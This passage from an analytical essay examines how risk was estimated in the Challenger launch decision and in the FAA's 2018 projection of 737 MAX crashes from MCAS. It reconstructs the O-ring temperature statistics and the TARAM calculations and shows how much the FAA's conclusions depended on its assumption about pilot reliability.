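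NASA's senior managers had also missed earlier warnings. In July 1985, after finding that a backup O-ring had eroded on an earlier flight, Marshall placed a launch constraint on the boosters, which meant someone had to address the problem before each flight. Mulloy waived it six times in a row. Neither Moore nor Aldrich knew of the constraint or the waivers, and the paperwork certifying Challenger's last flight, which was several inches thick, contained no mention of O-ring damage.

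Aldrich did hear about the ice directly from Rockwell, which built the orbiter (the part of the shuttle that carried the crew). At a meeting at 9 a.m. on launch day, Rockwell's representatives said they could not assure NASA that it was safe to fly, since nobody had launched with so much ice on the pad. Rockwell's managers in California thought they had advised against launching, but Aldrich thought he had heard about a small added risk that nobody could quantify, and three NASA managers told him to proceed. The Commission called Rockwell's advice ambiguous and found that the ice did not cause the accident. Getting a warning to the right person was still not enough, because Rockwell neither estimated the risk nor clearly opposed launching, and Aldrich could reasonably take its words either way.

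### Words in place of probabilities

Boisjoly could not quantify his concern. He said on the call that he and Thompson had been trying since October to get figures on the rubber's resilience. One of the charts, which he had taken unchanged from a briefing in Washington, included a warning of a "higher probability" that the backup ring would not seal if the first ring eroded through, but no figure for that probability.

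Thiokol's engineers had rated the chance that the backup would fail as low in the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, medium until 330 milliseconds and high after that. The National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, part of a review of NASA's methods after the accident, criticizes such scales. Two engineers may both write "unlikely" when one means 1 in 100 and the other 1 in a million, and a manager comparing their answers cannot tell that they differ.

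Thompson's bench tests came closest to measuring the danger. He compressed an O-ring between two plates, then pulled the plates apart at about the speed at which the joint opened. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when he stopped the test. A joint had to seal within a fraction of a second. Most flights at around 75°F had come back with undamaged seals, although the test result, taken literally, meant that joints should fail at that temperature. In a real booster, gas pressure helped push the ring into place. The test therefore gave a good reason to fear the cold, but it could not establish the temperature below which a launch was unsafe.

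### The missing flights

The argument about temperature depended on two flights, one launched at 53°F and one at 75°F. Seals had leaked on both, so temperature looked unimportant. It would have looked about as unimportant if the participants had considered all seven flights with seal damage. Those launched at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, and the coldest and the warmest had the most damage.

The people weighing the launch needed data from the flights without O-ring damage. Simonoff (1999) lists all 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA had recovered and inspected, and gives for each the number of damaged O-rings in the six main joints between booster segments.

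| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–81°F | 19 | 3 |

If damage had struck seven of the 23 flights at random, the chance that it would hit all four of the coldest would be

$$\binom{7}{4}\Big/\binom{23}{4}=\frac{35}{8855}\approx\frac{1}{250}.$$

This overstates the case a little, because the 63°F dividing line was chosen by looking at the data, but the pattern is still hard to dismiss.

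Accounts differ on whether anyone could have seen this pattern that night. The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley wrote in a 1989 introduction, reprinted by Cherry, that a plot of the damaged flights played an important part in the discussion. Edward Tufte, a writer on graphics, blamed the engineers for not drawing the full plot, which he claimed would have stopped the launch. Boisjoly and three co-authors replied in the Online Ethics Center's *Representation and Misrepresentation* that the engineers had O-ring temperatures for only two earlier flights. Boisjoly had asked for launch temperatures in September 1985 but had not received them. Even with the weather records, someone would have had to calculate the O-ring temperatures, which could differ from the air temperature by more than 10 degrees.

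Boisjoly was defending himself, but the testimony supports him, since the witnesses describe an argument about two flights and none of them recalls a wider set of temperatures. He also raises a technical objection in his article that weakens Tufte's claim. The engineers were less worried about erosion, in which hot gas wears away a ring that has sealed, than about blow-by, in which gas gets past a ring that has not sealed. The Commission's table shows blow-by in the main joints on only two of the 23 flights, at 53°F and 75°F, so a plot of blow-by alone would have shown no trend. The full plot is convincing only if one accepts that erosion and blow-by are related.

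### Estimating the risk at 31°F

Using data from all 23 flights, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated at least a 13 percent chance of a catastrophic failure in one of the main joints at 31°F, the temperature forecast for Challenger's O-rings. They estimated that waiting until the joints reached 60°F would have reduced the chance to about 2 percent. They made these estimates knowing which part had failed and that cold had contributed.

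They used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the probability of a yes-or-no event changes with some condition. The National Academies published a very similar calculation with its steps laid out. It treated each flight as six chances for a joint to suffer erosion, and fitted a curve to the results. With the test pressure that NASA was using by 1986, the curve is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=8.3-0.17\,t,$$

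where $p$ is the probability of erosion in one joint and $t$ is its temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. This gives about 1 percent at 75°F, 33 percent at 53°F and 95 percent at 31°F.

Erosion alone didn't destroy a shuttle, so the analysts added three further steps:

- **Gas gets past the first ring.** This had happened in 7 of 24 cases of erosion, or 29 percent.
- **The gas erodes the backup ring.** This had happened in 2 of those 7 cases, also 29 percent.
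- **The backup ring fails.** This had never happened, so there was no record to count.

The first two steps, combined with the 95 percent chance of erosion, give about 8 percent per joint. Everything then depends on the last step. If an eroded backup ring fails a quarter of the time, the chance of losing at least one of the six joints is

$$1-(1-0.079\times 0.25)^6\approx 0.11.$$

If the second ring fails one time in 20 after the first has failed, the estimated risk is about 2 percent. In July 1985 Boisjoly had written that if the first ring failed in one of these joints, the outcome would be a "jump ball." That suggests roughly even odds, which would put the estimate at 22 percent.

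Temperature adds another large uncertainty. The earlier flights took place between 53°F and 81°F, and the forecast was 31°F, 22 degrees colder than any of them. The curve may not keep its shape that far below the data. The National Academies' 90 percent interval for erosion at 31°F ran from 50 to 100 percent. Even after assuming that the backup would fail a quarter of the time, its interval for losing a joint ran from 1 to 12 percent.

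These uncertainties matter much less for NASA's choice between launching in the cold and waiting. The backup ring's unknown failure rate affects the risk estimates for both cold and warm launches, so it largely cancels out when the two are compared. At 60°F the curve gives a 13 percent chance of erosion per joint, about a seventh of the chance at 31°F. An analyst could have told Aldrich that waiting for a warmer day would cut the risk severalfold, without knowing whether the risk was 2 percent or 20 percent. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 for an ordinary flight would have been less useful, because it did not account for the weather.

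### The "safety factor of three"

Thiokol's managers returned to the call with two reasons for launching. They said that the first O-ring could erode three times as deeply as in the previous worst case and still seal, and that if it failed to seal, the backup ring was in position and would seal instead.

The margin came from an experiment in which engineers cut pieces out of O-rings and found that a ring still sealed with 0.125 inch missing. On the cold flight of January 1985, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of 0.038 inch, which gives the factor of three. But erosion had been deeper on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, when a ring in one of the same joints lost 0.053 inch, which lowers the factor to 2.4. In April 1985, gas eroded a ring in the joint between the booster and its nozzle to a depth of 0.171 inch, deeper than the largest cut in the experiment.

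Feynman objected to calling this a safety factor. Engineers may design a bridge to carry three times its expected load, to allow for bad materials or an unusually heavy truck. If an ordinary load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge does not have a safety factor of three, even though it is still standing, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all. The O-rings were not supposed to erode either. Erosion meant that the joint was behaving in a way its designers hadn't expected, so the depth of past erosion was a poor guide to how deep it would go on the next flight.

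Thiokol had a theory of why erosion would stop. Hot gas came through small holes in the putty, and the flow would stop once the gas had filled the space in front of the O-ring. Engineers calculated that this could remove at most 0.090 inch of the ring. A ring with 0.095 inch missing had sealed in the laboratory, so the calculated margin was 0.005 inch. Feynman found that the calculation used a curve fitted to scattered data, with some points at twice the predicted value and others at half. An error of that size would be many times larger than the margin.

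Mulloy explained the 0.171-inch erosion by arguing that the 0.090-inch limit applied only to a ring that had sealed, and this one never had. He blamed a leak test done at too low a pressure, which let an unsealed ring pass because the putty could hold back the air on its own. NASA therefore raised the pressure, but the stronger test blew more holes in the putty, which let in more hot gas. The share of flights with nozzle joint damage rose from 12 percent to 56 percent after one pressure increase and to 88 percent after another. Mulloy and Thiokol's engineers knew about this side effect and accepted it to be sure each ring was in place.

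His answer also undermines the case for launching Challenger. Boisjoly worried that a cold ring wouldn't seal in time. The managers had answered him with a limit on how deeply the ring would erode, but if that limit holds only when the ring seals, it doesn't address his concern.

Since December 1982, NASA's critical items list had classed the joint as having no reliable backup, because the metal could bend far enough to leave the backup ring loose. Managers at Marshall and Thiokol signed documents with that classification but still believed the backup ring would work except in the worst combinations of part sizes. They may have been right about most flights in warm weather, but nobody had accounted for the stiffness of cold rubber when making that judgment.

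### Habit and pressure

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that all this could happen without anyone breaking the rules. She called the process the normalization of deviance. Engineers found something the design did not allow for, studied it and decided the risk was acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. The successful flight became part of the evidence for accepting slightly worse damage next time. To the people involved, each step looked like careful engineering, and the launch decision followed the same procedures as earlier ones.

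Much of the Commission's evidence fits this account. When the shuttle began flying, nobody expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. By March 1984, NASA's top-level review was approving a flight while "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion." After the cold flight of January 1985, Thiokol concluded that gas leaking past a ring is "not desirable but is acceptable." Marshall's booster office stopped classifying erosion as an anomaly, so Aldrich received no anomaly reports about it. By the time Boisjoly spoke on 27 January, Marshall's managers had been hearing about damaged seals and deciding to fly for years.

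Experiments published by Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley in 2008 suggest that this habit is not unique to NASA. In one, people rated the manager of a fictional space mission about the same whether the mission had gone well or had narrowly escaped disaster through luck. In another, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive on when a storm might damage it. Those who knew that earlier drives had come through similar conditions unharmed were more willing to take the risk. Driving a simulated rover is very different from launching a shuttle with a crew, and the experiments can't show what Mulloy or Mason was thinking. But they make it easier to understand how capable people could be reassured by a scorched O-ring.

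Vaughan's claim that people followed the rules is harder to accept in full. Waivers were a legitimate procedure, as she stressed, but NASA's rules also required Marshall to report launch constraints to Aldrich's office, and Marshall did not. According to the Commission, Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems to themselves. *Power to Explore*, an official NASA history of Marshall, sums up what the Commission found as a failure to prevent a predictable accident.

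The Commission also put more weight on pressure. It concluded that Thiokol had reversed its advice at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer." Thiokol had reason to worry about losing NASA's business, since Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that NASA might give the booster contract to a competitor if the seal problem dragged on. NASA also had reason to keep flying. According to Boisjoly and his co-authors, waiting for a new joint would have grounded the shuttle for two years. Mason denied that Marshall's remarks had made much difference to him, and said that managers were used to them.

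Habit and pressure probably explain different parts of the evening. Mulloy's case for launching repeated reasoning that Marshall had used since 1982, and he would likely have made it without schedule pressure. Thiokol's reversal is much harder to explain by habit. Its managers backed their engineers at 10:30 and overruled them by 11:00. They received no new measurements in that half hour, and although Mason said the test of the cut O-rings had not come across clearly before, that test was an old one. The difference was that they now knew their customer didn't like their recommendation.

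## How the FAA calculated about 15 further crashes

Unlike Thiokol's engineers in 1986, FAA staff in 2018 had a standard procedure for turning a known defect into an expected number of crashes, and they applied it to MCAS five weeks after the Lion Air accident. They projected 15.4 fatal accidents and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet. They essentially multiplied about 1,540 false activations of MCAS by a 1 in 100 chance that the pilots would fail to cope. The 1 in 100 was a judgment, apparently not based on measurements. With almost any other figure, the FAA would still have concluded that Boeing had to fix the software, but its conclusion that the aircraft could fly in the meantime depended on the figure it chose.

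### From a fault to a number of deaths

The FAA uses the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) when someone finds a possible defect in airliners that are already in service. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), a review that Congress required after the crashes, gives the basic formula as

$$\text{fleet risk}=\text{expected occurrences}\times P(\text{unsafe outcome}\mid\text{occurrence})\times\text{severity}.$$

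An analyst calculates the expected number of occurrences by multiplying the fault's estimated rate by all the flying the fleet has left, including flights by aircraft not yet built. The rate can be constant or rise as parts wear out. House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure staff call the 737 MAX analysis a "random" risk analysis, which suggests that the FAA used a constant rate.

The middle term is the conditional probability that the fault leads to an accident. The analyst is supposed to trace the chain of events from fault to accident. For MCAS, a sensor gives a falsely high angle-of-attack reading, the software pushes the nose down, the pilots fail to stop it, and the aircraft hits the ground. FAA staff used a single number for the pilots' response to represent everything after MCAS activated.

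If the analyst is counting accidents, severity is the share of people on board who die, so a crash that kills half of them counts as half an accident. To count deaths instead, the analyst multiplies that share by the number of people on board.

Suppose that at the hypothetical airline with ten aircraft, a sensor fails once in 1,000 flights, and the crew loses control in one of every 100 failures. Over its next 300,000 flights, the airline should expect 300 sensor failures and three crashes. If a crash typically kills half the people on board, those three crashes would count as 1.5 weighted accidents under TARAM.

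Finding good inputs is much harder than doing this multiplication. The National Academies point out that the FAA's main data-sharing system doesn't cover operations worldwide, and that manufacturers can choose whether to share the data behind their reports. Both gaps mattered for the 737 MAX, because the first crash happened in Indonesia and Boeing held the results of the most relevant test of how pilots react.

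### Five measures and their guidelines

TARAM produces several risk figures. Two help the FAA decide whether a defect needs correcting. The others help it decide how quickly to correct the defect, and cover either the next 90 days or the correction period, which the FAA calls the control program.

| Measure | What it estimates | Guideline for passenger airliners |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected fleet risk | Weighted fatal accidents over the fleet's remaining life | 0.02 |
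| Uncorrected individual risk | Chance of death per flight hour if nobody corrects the defect | 1 in 10 million |
| 90-day fleet risk | Deaths in the next 90 days | None; it ranks defects by urgency |
| Fleet risk during correction | Deaths before the correction is complete | 3 |
| Individual risk during correction | Chance of death per flight hour in that period | 1 in a million for urgent action; 1 in 100,000 for "not airworthy" |

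The lifetime guideline is measured in accidents, while the guideline for the correction period is measured in deaths. The FAA's analysis of the 737 MAX used a figure of about 190 deaths per crash, so three expected deaths amounted to about 0.016 crashes, or roughly a 1 in 63 chance of a crash. This is close to the lifetime guideline of 0.02 accidents, but that guideline limits the risk over several decades, and the guideline for the correction period allows nearly as much risk in a few months. A defect can therefore exceed the lifetime guideline hundreds of times and still meet the other one if the repair comes soon.

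The individual measures exist because a fleet total depends on the fleet's size. If only five aircraft have a fault, the expected number of accidents may be tiny even though each of those aircraft is dangerous to board.

The FAA published these guidelines in 2011. It based them on accident rates from 2002 to 2006 and chose values that roughly matched the decisions its offices were already making. The guidelines are limits, not targets, so a correction that keeps expected deaths just under three may still be too slow. The FAA also calculates how long a defect can stay uncorrected before expected deaths reach three, and calls this the "outer marker time."

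No TARAM result automatically grounds an aircraft. Only the FAA's administrator can ground one, and the National Academies thought analysts should not have a numerical threshold for doing so. The closest thing to a threshold in the table is the "not airworthy" guideline, a risk level above which airliners should not carry passengers for any length of time.

### Rebuilding the December 2018 calculation

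FAA staff entered their results on a form for the Corrective Action Review Board. *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House Transportation Committee's record of a hearing on 11 December 2019, reproduces the form. The form and what the FAA told the committee's staff at a briefing provide enough information to reconstruct most of the calculation.

The FAA's 4,800 aircraft, flying for 30 years, add up to 144,000 aircraft-years. To get 15.4 crashes with one crew in 100 failing, the agency must have expected about

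$$\frac{15.4}{0.01}=1{,}540$$

false activations, or one for every 94 years that an aircraft spends in service. An airline with 94 of these aircraft would see about one a year.

The FAA assumed that a crash would kill everyone on board, plus five people on the ground for every 100 on the aircraft. Dividing 2,921 deaths by 15.4 crashes gives about 190 deaths per crash, which implies about 181 people on board. TARAM's formula for uncorrected fleet risk already includes severity, so the 15.4 may be a weighted figure that counts the deaths on the ground. In that case, the FAA expected about 1,470 false activations and 14.7 crashes, a difference too small to affect any conclusion.

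The result was 770 times the lifetime guideline of 0.02. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the committee, said he knew of no other certified airliner with such an analysis. He also said that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer fatal accidents (Marco News, *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes*, 2019). The comparison is a little unfair to the 737 MAX, because the projection grows with fleet size and Boeing expected to sell many of the aircraft. The same defect in a fleet of 480 aircraft would have produced a projection of 1.5 crashes.

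Boeing's own TARAM worksheet, from 15 November 2018, appears to give a total of 2.1 fatal accidents and 378 deaths. The FAA's accident total was seven times as high because Boeing counted only 560 aircraft, its estimate of the fleet's size by the time of the correction, and left out those it would build later. Boeing's estimate per aircraft was slightly higher than the FAA's, at 0.0038 accidents against 0.0032, so the two seem to have agreed about how dangerous the defect was. Even Boeing's total was about 100 times the guideline.

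The risk to an individual passenger looks much less alarming. If each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year, the fleet flies 432 million hours in all, and the FAA's projection implies a chance of death from this defect of about 3.6 in 100 million per hour. That is several times the average risk from all causes on American airliners when the FAA set its guidelines, around 1 in 100 million. But it is about a third of the individual guideline of 1 in 10 million. The defect therefore met the individual guideline but exceeded the fleet guideline, and exceeding either is enough to call for a correction.

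By the same arithmetic, if every crew had failed to cope, the fleet would have had 1,540 crashes and the risk would have been 3.6 in a million per hour. That is above the guideline for urgent action but below the "not airworthy" guideline of 10 in a million. Given the FAA's assumptions about how often the sensor would mislead MCAS, the estimated risk would have stayed below 10 in a million whatever the FAA assumed about the pilots' abilities.

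At the hearing, DeFazio cited a stricter standard, saying that the normal one was a probability of one in a billion. Boeing used a similar threshold, and its safety review board decided on 15 November that the chance of losing an aircraft because a crew responded wrongly to a bad sensor was above one in a billion per flight. The FAA's projection of roughly 1 in 14 million per flight was about 70 times that threshold. An aircraft can far exceed the risk allowed for a new design and still be within some of the limits for continued flying.

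### The fleet's life and the emergency directive

Published accounts of the projection differ on how long the FAA expected the fleet to fly. House staff, who had the form and the briefing, give 30 years. Marco News gives about 45, and The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* gives 30 to 40. The House figure has the best support. The others may describe something slightly different. If each aircraft flies for 30 years and Boeing builds them over 15, the last will retire 45 years after the first enters service.

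The total of 15.4 crashes already covers the whole life of the fleet, so it stays the same whichever lifespan an analyst assumes for each aircraft. The assumed lifespan affects only the average risk per year, which would be a third lower if each aircraft flew for 45 years instead of 30.

The disagreement about the emergency directive affects the number's meaning more. The FAA issued the directive on 7 November and completed the analysis on 3 December, as FlightGlobal reported, and the form treats the directive as an action already taken. House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure staff also state that the projection applied "even with" the directive but without new software. Marco News, however, described the projection as the number of crashes if nobody made improvements after the Lion Air accident, which readers could take to mean that pilots received no warning.

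"Uncorrected" therefore meant that Boeing had not fixed MCAS, although pilots had received the FAA's interim instructions. The FAA expected 1 in 100 crews to fail despite these instructions, and its projection of about 15 crashes already took them into account.

### The months before the fix

Whether the aircraft could keep flying until Boeing replaced the software depended on the risk during that correction period. One row of the form appears to compare 2.01 expected deaths in that period with the guideline of 3. FAA staff wrote on the form that the fleet risk was "sufficiently low to allow continued operations" until the aircraft had the new software.

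It is possible to check roughly whether 2.01 is consistent with the lifetime projection. The following figures are a reconstruction and do not come from the FAA. Boeing's deliveries took the fleet from nearly 240 aircraft to 387 between the two crashes, so assume that about 310 were flying on average. Assume also that false activations happen at the same average rate throughout the fleet's life. The crashes were 132 days apart, which gives

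$$310\times\frac{132}{365}\approx 112\ \text{aircraft-years}.$$

At one false activation per 94 aircraft-years, the expected totals for the fleet over those 132 days were about 1.2 false activations, 0.012 crashes and 2.3 deaths. Under the FAA's assumptions, there was about a 70 percent chance that at least one more crew would face a false activation in that time. The chance of another crash was only about 1 in 83, because the FAA expected nearly every crew to recover.

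The 2.3 deaths are close to the form's 2.01, but the two cover different periods. The FAA expected the software by July 2019, almost eight months after it completed the analysis. If the fleet had stayed at 310 aircraft until the end of July, the same method would give about four deaths, above the guideline. Further deliveries would raise the figure, while assuming a 45-year life would lower it to just under three. The FAA's 2.01 deaths correspond to about 99 aircraft-years of flying, or three months for a fleet of 400. Its staff presumably used a shorter correction period or a lower rate for the early years.

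These figures are all fairly close to three. Rough inputs were good enough for the lifetime projection because it was far above its guideline, but the near-term estimate was so close to its guideline that ordinary input errors could move it to the other side.

### How much depended on the pilots

Every estimate is proportional to the crew's chance of failing, so changing that chance tenfold changes each estimate tenfold. The table keeps the number of false activations fixed at 1,540 over the fleet's life and uses the reconstruction above for the 132 days.

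| Crews that fail | Crashes over the fleet's life | Multiple of the lifetime guideline | Crashes in 132 days | Deaths in 132 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 7,700 | 0.12 | 23 |
| 1 in 100 | 15.4 | 770 | 0.012 | 2.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 77 | 0.0012 | 0.2 |

If pilots had been ten times as reliable as the FAA assumed, the risk from the defect would still have been 77 times the lifetime guideline. Meeting the guideline would have required that no more than about one crew in 77,000 fail. Nobody could plausibly claim that pilots were that reliable in an emergency that had just killed 189 people, so the case for replacing the software did not depend on an accurate estimate of pilot reliability.

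The near-term result had no such margin. If the form's estimate of 2.01 deaths was based on one crew in 100 failing, a rate of one in 67 would have raised it to the limit of three. No one can tell those two rates apart by intuition. At one in 10, the estimate would have been about 20 deaths, and expected deaths for a fleet of 310 aircraft would have reached the limit in less than three weeks.

An analyst who is unsure about the pilots should also expect more crashes than the middle estimate implies. Suppose that failure rates of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 all seem equally likely. The average of the three is

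$$\frac{0.1+0.01+0.001}{3}=0.037,$$

or about one crew in 27. The expected number of lifetime crashes rises from 15.4 to 57, and the form's 2.01 deaths become about 7. The pessimistic case adds much more to the average than the optimistic case takes away.

Analysts had little reason to do this under TARAM. According to the National Academies, its guidance is to compare a single estimate with a single guideline, without any range of uncertainty. In practice, analysts sometimes tried different assumptions and presented the results to the review board. A three-row table would have been enough to show the board that its two conclusions about the 737 MAX were not equally secure.

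### Where 1 in 100 came from

The FAA seems to have had little basis for estimating how often pilots would fail. The Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that the agency lacked quantifiable data on how pilots react to abnormal situations, as HSToday reported. The National Academies found that the FAA generally relied on expert opinion for the probabilities behind its corrective actions, and that FAA staff saw a need for objective data.

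There were reasons to think that pilots would do well. Stephen Dickson, who became the FAA's administrator after both crashes, told the committee that every pilot learns in initial training how to handle a stabilizer that moves on its own. The remedy was to switch off its electric motor and trim the aircraft by hand. He had experienced the problem himself, and said that crews had "plenty of time" to deal with it. By December 2018, pilots also had information that the Lion Air crew had lacked. The emergency directive had told them which procedure to use, and on 10 November Boeing had sent airlines a description of MCAS.

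But a false activation of MCAS didn't look much like the emergency that pilots had practiced. The same faulty sensor could also make the control column shake to warn of a stall, make the column heavier to pull, and set off warnings that the airspeed readings disagreed. Boeing's safety review board noted in November 2018 that these effects could complicate the crew's response. Mica Endsley, a human factors specialist and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the signs differed significantly from those of an ordinary runaway stabilizer, which made the problem slower to diagnose. The directive listed many possible symptoms but didn't mention MCAS or require training on it.

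MCAS could also activate repeatedly. Each activation moved the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, according to Boeing's slides in the House Transportation Committee's hearing record, so a full activation took a little over nine seconds. A pilot could interrupt it with the trim switch on the control column, but if the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot released the switch. On the Lion Air flight it activated more than 20 times. Two weeks after the FAA completed its projection, Boeing told the agency it had assumed during development that repeated activations were no worse than one.

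In late 2012, a Boeing test pilot in the company's simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS. The pilot judged the outcome "catastrophic," meaning that a real aircraft would have been lost. At the time of certification, the FAA assumed in its guidance that pilots would recognize and react to such a problem within four seconds.

Boeing noted the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. According to House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure staff, Boeing could not find any record of having told the FAA, so the people who chose 1 in 100 probably didn't know about the result. The staff thought the test showed that the FAA had grossly overestimated how many crews would cope.

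If the three failure rates are equally likely at first, as before, one failure in one simulator attempt raises the probability of the 1 in 10 rate from a third to about 90 percent, because a pilot is ten times as likely to fail at that rate as at 1 in 100. The average failure rate rises from one crew in 27 to one in 11, which would mean about 140 crashes over the life of the fleet.

This calculation is valid only if the session was the only one, or if someone picked it without knowing how it ended. Boeing's engineers may have recorded it because it went badly. If 99 other sessions had gone well, one failure would be consistent with the FAA's assumption of 1 in 100. The test also took place years before Boeing gave MCAS a larger role during flight testing, so the pilot faced a different version of the software. On the other hand, a test pilot is probably better prepared for an unusual failure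 than most airline crews. The result is a good reason to doubt the 1 in 100 figure, but it isn't enough to estimate a better one.

The FAA also had two cases from actual service: the Lion Air accident and the same aircraft's previous flight, when MCAS also misfired but the crew recovered. One failure in two attempts is as weak as the simulator evidence and is biased in a similar way, because nobody would have been studying MCAS in December 2018 if both crews had landed safely. Neither crew had received the directive, either.

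To estimate the rate properly, the FAA would have had to put ordinary airline crews in a simulator, without telling them what was about to happen, and count how many lost the aircraft. Even a modest trial could have ruled out the worst cases. If one crew in 10 fails, the chance that 30 crews in a row all succeed is

$$0.9^{30}\approx 0.04.$$

Showing with the same confidence that the rate was no worse than 1 in 100 would have required testing about 300 crews without a failure. Such tests also need to be protected from people with a stake in the result. Senate Commerce Committee investigators found that Boeing inappropriately influenced the FAA's later tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure, which the agency ran before letting the 737 MAX fly again.

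## What the FAA did with its projections

The lifetime projection of about 15 crashes supported a decision the FAA had already made. According to written answers from Dickson in the House Transportation Committee's hearing record, the agency had decided by the time it issued its emergency directive on 7 November 2018 that Boeing would have to redesign MCAS. FAA staff completed the projection on 3 December. The Corrective Action Review Board still had to decide whether airlines could keep flying the aircraft until the new software arrived. The relevant estimate for that decision was much smaller, at about two expected deaths.

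### The directive of 7 November

On 6 November, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin that listed the symptoms of a false angle-of-attack reading and pointed pilots to the checklist for a runaway stabilizer. The next day, the FAA ordered crews to follow the same checklist and listed nearly identical symptoms. FAA staff had named MCAS in their draft, but the agency removed the name. Dickson later explained that the pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS, so an unfamiliar name might confuse a crew in an emergency. The FAA wanted pilots to deal with the runaway stabilizer instead of troubleshooting MCAS.

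This reasoning has some merit, because the remedy was the same whatever was moving the stabilizer. Boeing's bulletin also described the behavior fairly well, including the repeated movements, without naming MCAS. But the case for leaving out the name did not last long, because Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after many of them had asked for more information, and newspapers were reporting on it within two days.

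Endsley thought the directive was "clearly insufficient for preventing the second accident." She wrote this after the second accident, but her argument that crews would be slow to recognize the problem did not depend on hindsight. A crew has to identify the emergency before it can choose the right checklist.

### The board's decision

The board belonged to the FAA's aircraft certification office in Seattle. House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure staff date the board's review of the analysis to 11 December, while Dickson listed meetings on 28 November, 12 December and 6 February. The first meeting came before the analysis was complete, so the board presumably saw an early version. In a passage about these meetings, Dickson also wrote that the Seattle office had recommended the emergency directive "after reviewing the available information," but the FAA had issued that directive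 three weeks before the first meeting. His answer therefore doesn't explain well how the board used the projection.

The board's form shows that the lifetime risk was far enough above the guideline to make a correction mandatory, but no result could require a grounding, which was up to the administrator. Staff argued for continued flights because they expected 2.01 deaths before the correction, which was below the limit of 3.

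Nearly all of the 15 crashes the FAA predicted fell in the decades after July 2019, by which time it expected the aircraft to have new software. The common criticism that it predicted those crashes and let the aircraft fly anyway is therefore only half right. For the months before July 2019, the FAA's estimate was 2.01 expected deaths, which at about 190 deaths per crash meant roughly a 1 in 95 chance of another crash. The board accepted that risk. Some people would find it too high for an airliner model that had just had a crash that killed 189 people, but the FAA had decided how much risk to tolerate during a correction when it published its guidelines in 2011. The board applied that judgment to an estimate that depended on a guess about pilots.

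The schedule was uncertain too. On 27 November, Boeing officials told the union that represents American Airlines' pilots that the software might be ready in about six weeks, in early January. The FAA expected it in July. Every extra week and every new aircraft added to the expected deaths.

The FAA also had options between grounding the fleet and carrying on as before. Stopping deliveries would have reduced flying before the second crash by less than a quarter, although House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure staff criticized the growth of the fleet. If the fleet had stayed at 240 aircraft after the Lion Air crash, it would have flown about 87 aircraft-years in that period instead of 112. Training could have helped more, since a simulator session that halved the share of crews who failed to cope would have halved the risk across the whole fleet.

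### New information over the winter

Boeing gave the FAA a long presentation on the development of MCAS on 17 December, two weeks after the agency completed its projection. Besides its assumption about repeated activations, Boeing disclosed that it had finished its analysis of single and multiple failures before it made MCAS more powerful during flight testing, and had not redone it afterward. Boeing had also identified false data from a single sensor as a possible failure, but had left it out of that analysis on the basis of "engineering judgment." The company concluded that none of this broke the FAA's rules.

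In January 2019 the FAA office that oversees Boeing began its own review of MCAS. The Department of Transportation's inspector general later called this the agency's first detailed analysis of the system, according to House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure staff. So FAA staff had calculated the risk from MCAS before anyone at the agency had studied it closely. The office's draft, dated 8 February, found that Boeing had complied with the rules. FAA managers were still reviewing the draft when the second aircraft crashed.

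Both the presentation and the review gave the FAA reason to revisit the assumption that 99 crews in 100 would cope. The board could have done so when it met on 6 February, but Dickson gave only the date of the meeting and did not mention any change to the estimate.

The FAA questioned Boeing about training for the new software. On 30 January, Boeing proposed the lowest level of training, which involves only reading, arguing that the differences MCAS made to the aircraft did not affect pilots' skills or flight safety. The FAA defines this level as suitable only if a pilot could skip or forget the material without making the flight less safe. On 1 March, the head of the FAA board that sets training requirements for the 737 MAX replied that the agency was concerned the change might not qualify. He still agreed to evaluate the proposal with simulator tests on 13 March, and the FAA grounded the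 aircraft that afternoon.

### Who saw the number

The staff who prepared the projection and the board both saw it, but the evidence that anyone above them did is much weaker. Bahrami, the head of aviation safety, told House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure staff in December 2019 that he knew the method but was "not familiar with the details" of this analysis. He still believed that FAA officials had used the process properly. Elsewhere the committee staff describe him as unaware of the analysis, which is a stronger claim than the words they quote from him.

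Bahrami said he relied on his team and got technical information through its directors. The interviewers asked whether he had seen serious red flags in several things the FAA had learned after the Lion Air crash, including MCAS's reliance on one sensor and the lack of a risk assessment for its redesign. He said he had not, because the design of the flight deck relied on pilots to intervene.

On 14 February 2019, ten weeks after staff finished the projection, Bahrami briefed DeFazio and Rick Larsen, who chaired the aviation subcommittee. The FAA described the Lion Air crash to them as a "one-off." An official could have said this sincerely, since the agency estimated about a 1 percent chance of another crash before the fix. But under the same assumptions, MCAS was likely to misfire on another crew, who would then have to save the aircraft. The FAA apparently did not tell the two congressmen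 how much its estimate depended on those pilots.

DeFazio later asked the FAA to list everyone in its aviation safety branch and the administrator's office who had received the analysis before the second crash, and when they received it. The FAA replied that the committee had already interviewed the staff who prepared it. This did not answer the question, and it left open whether Daniel Elwell, the acting administrator at the time, had ever seen the projection.

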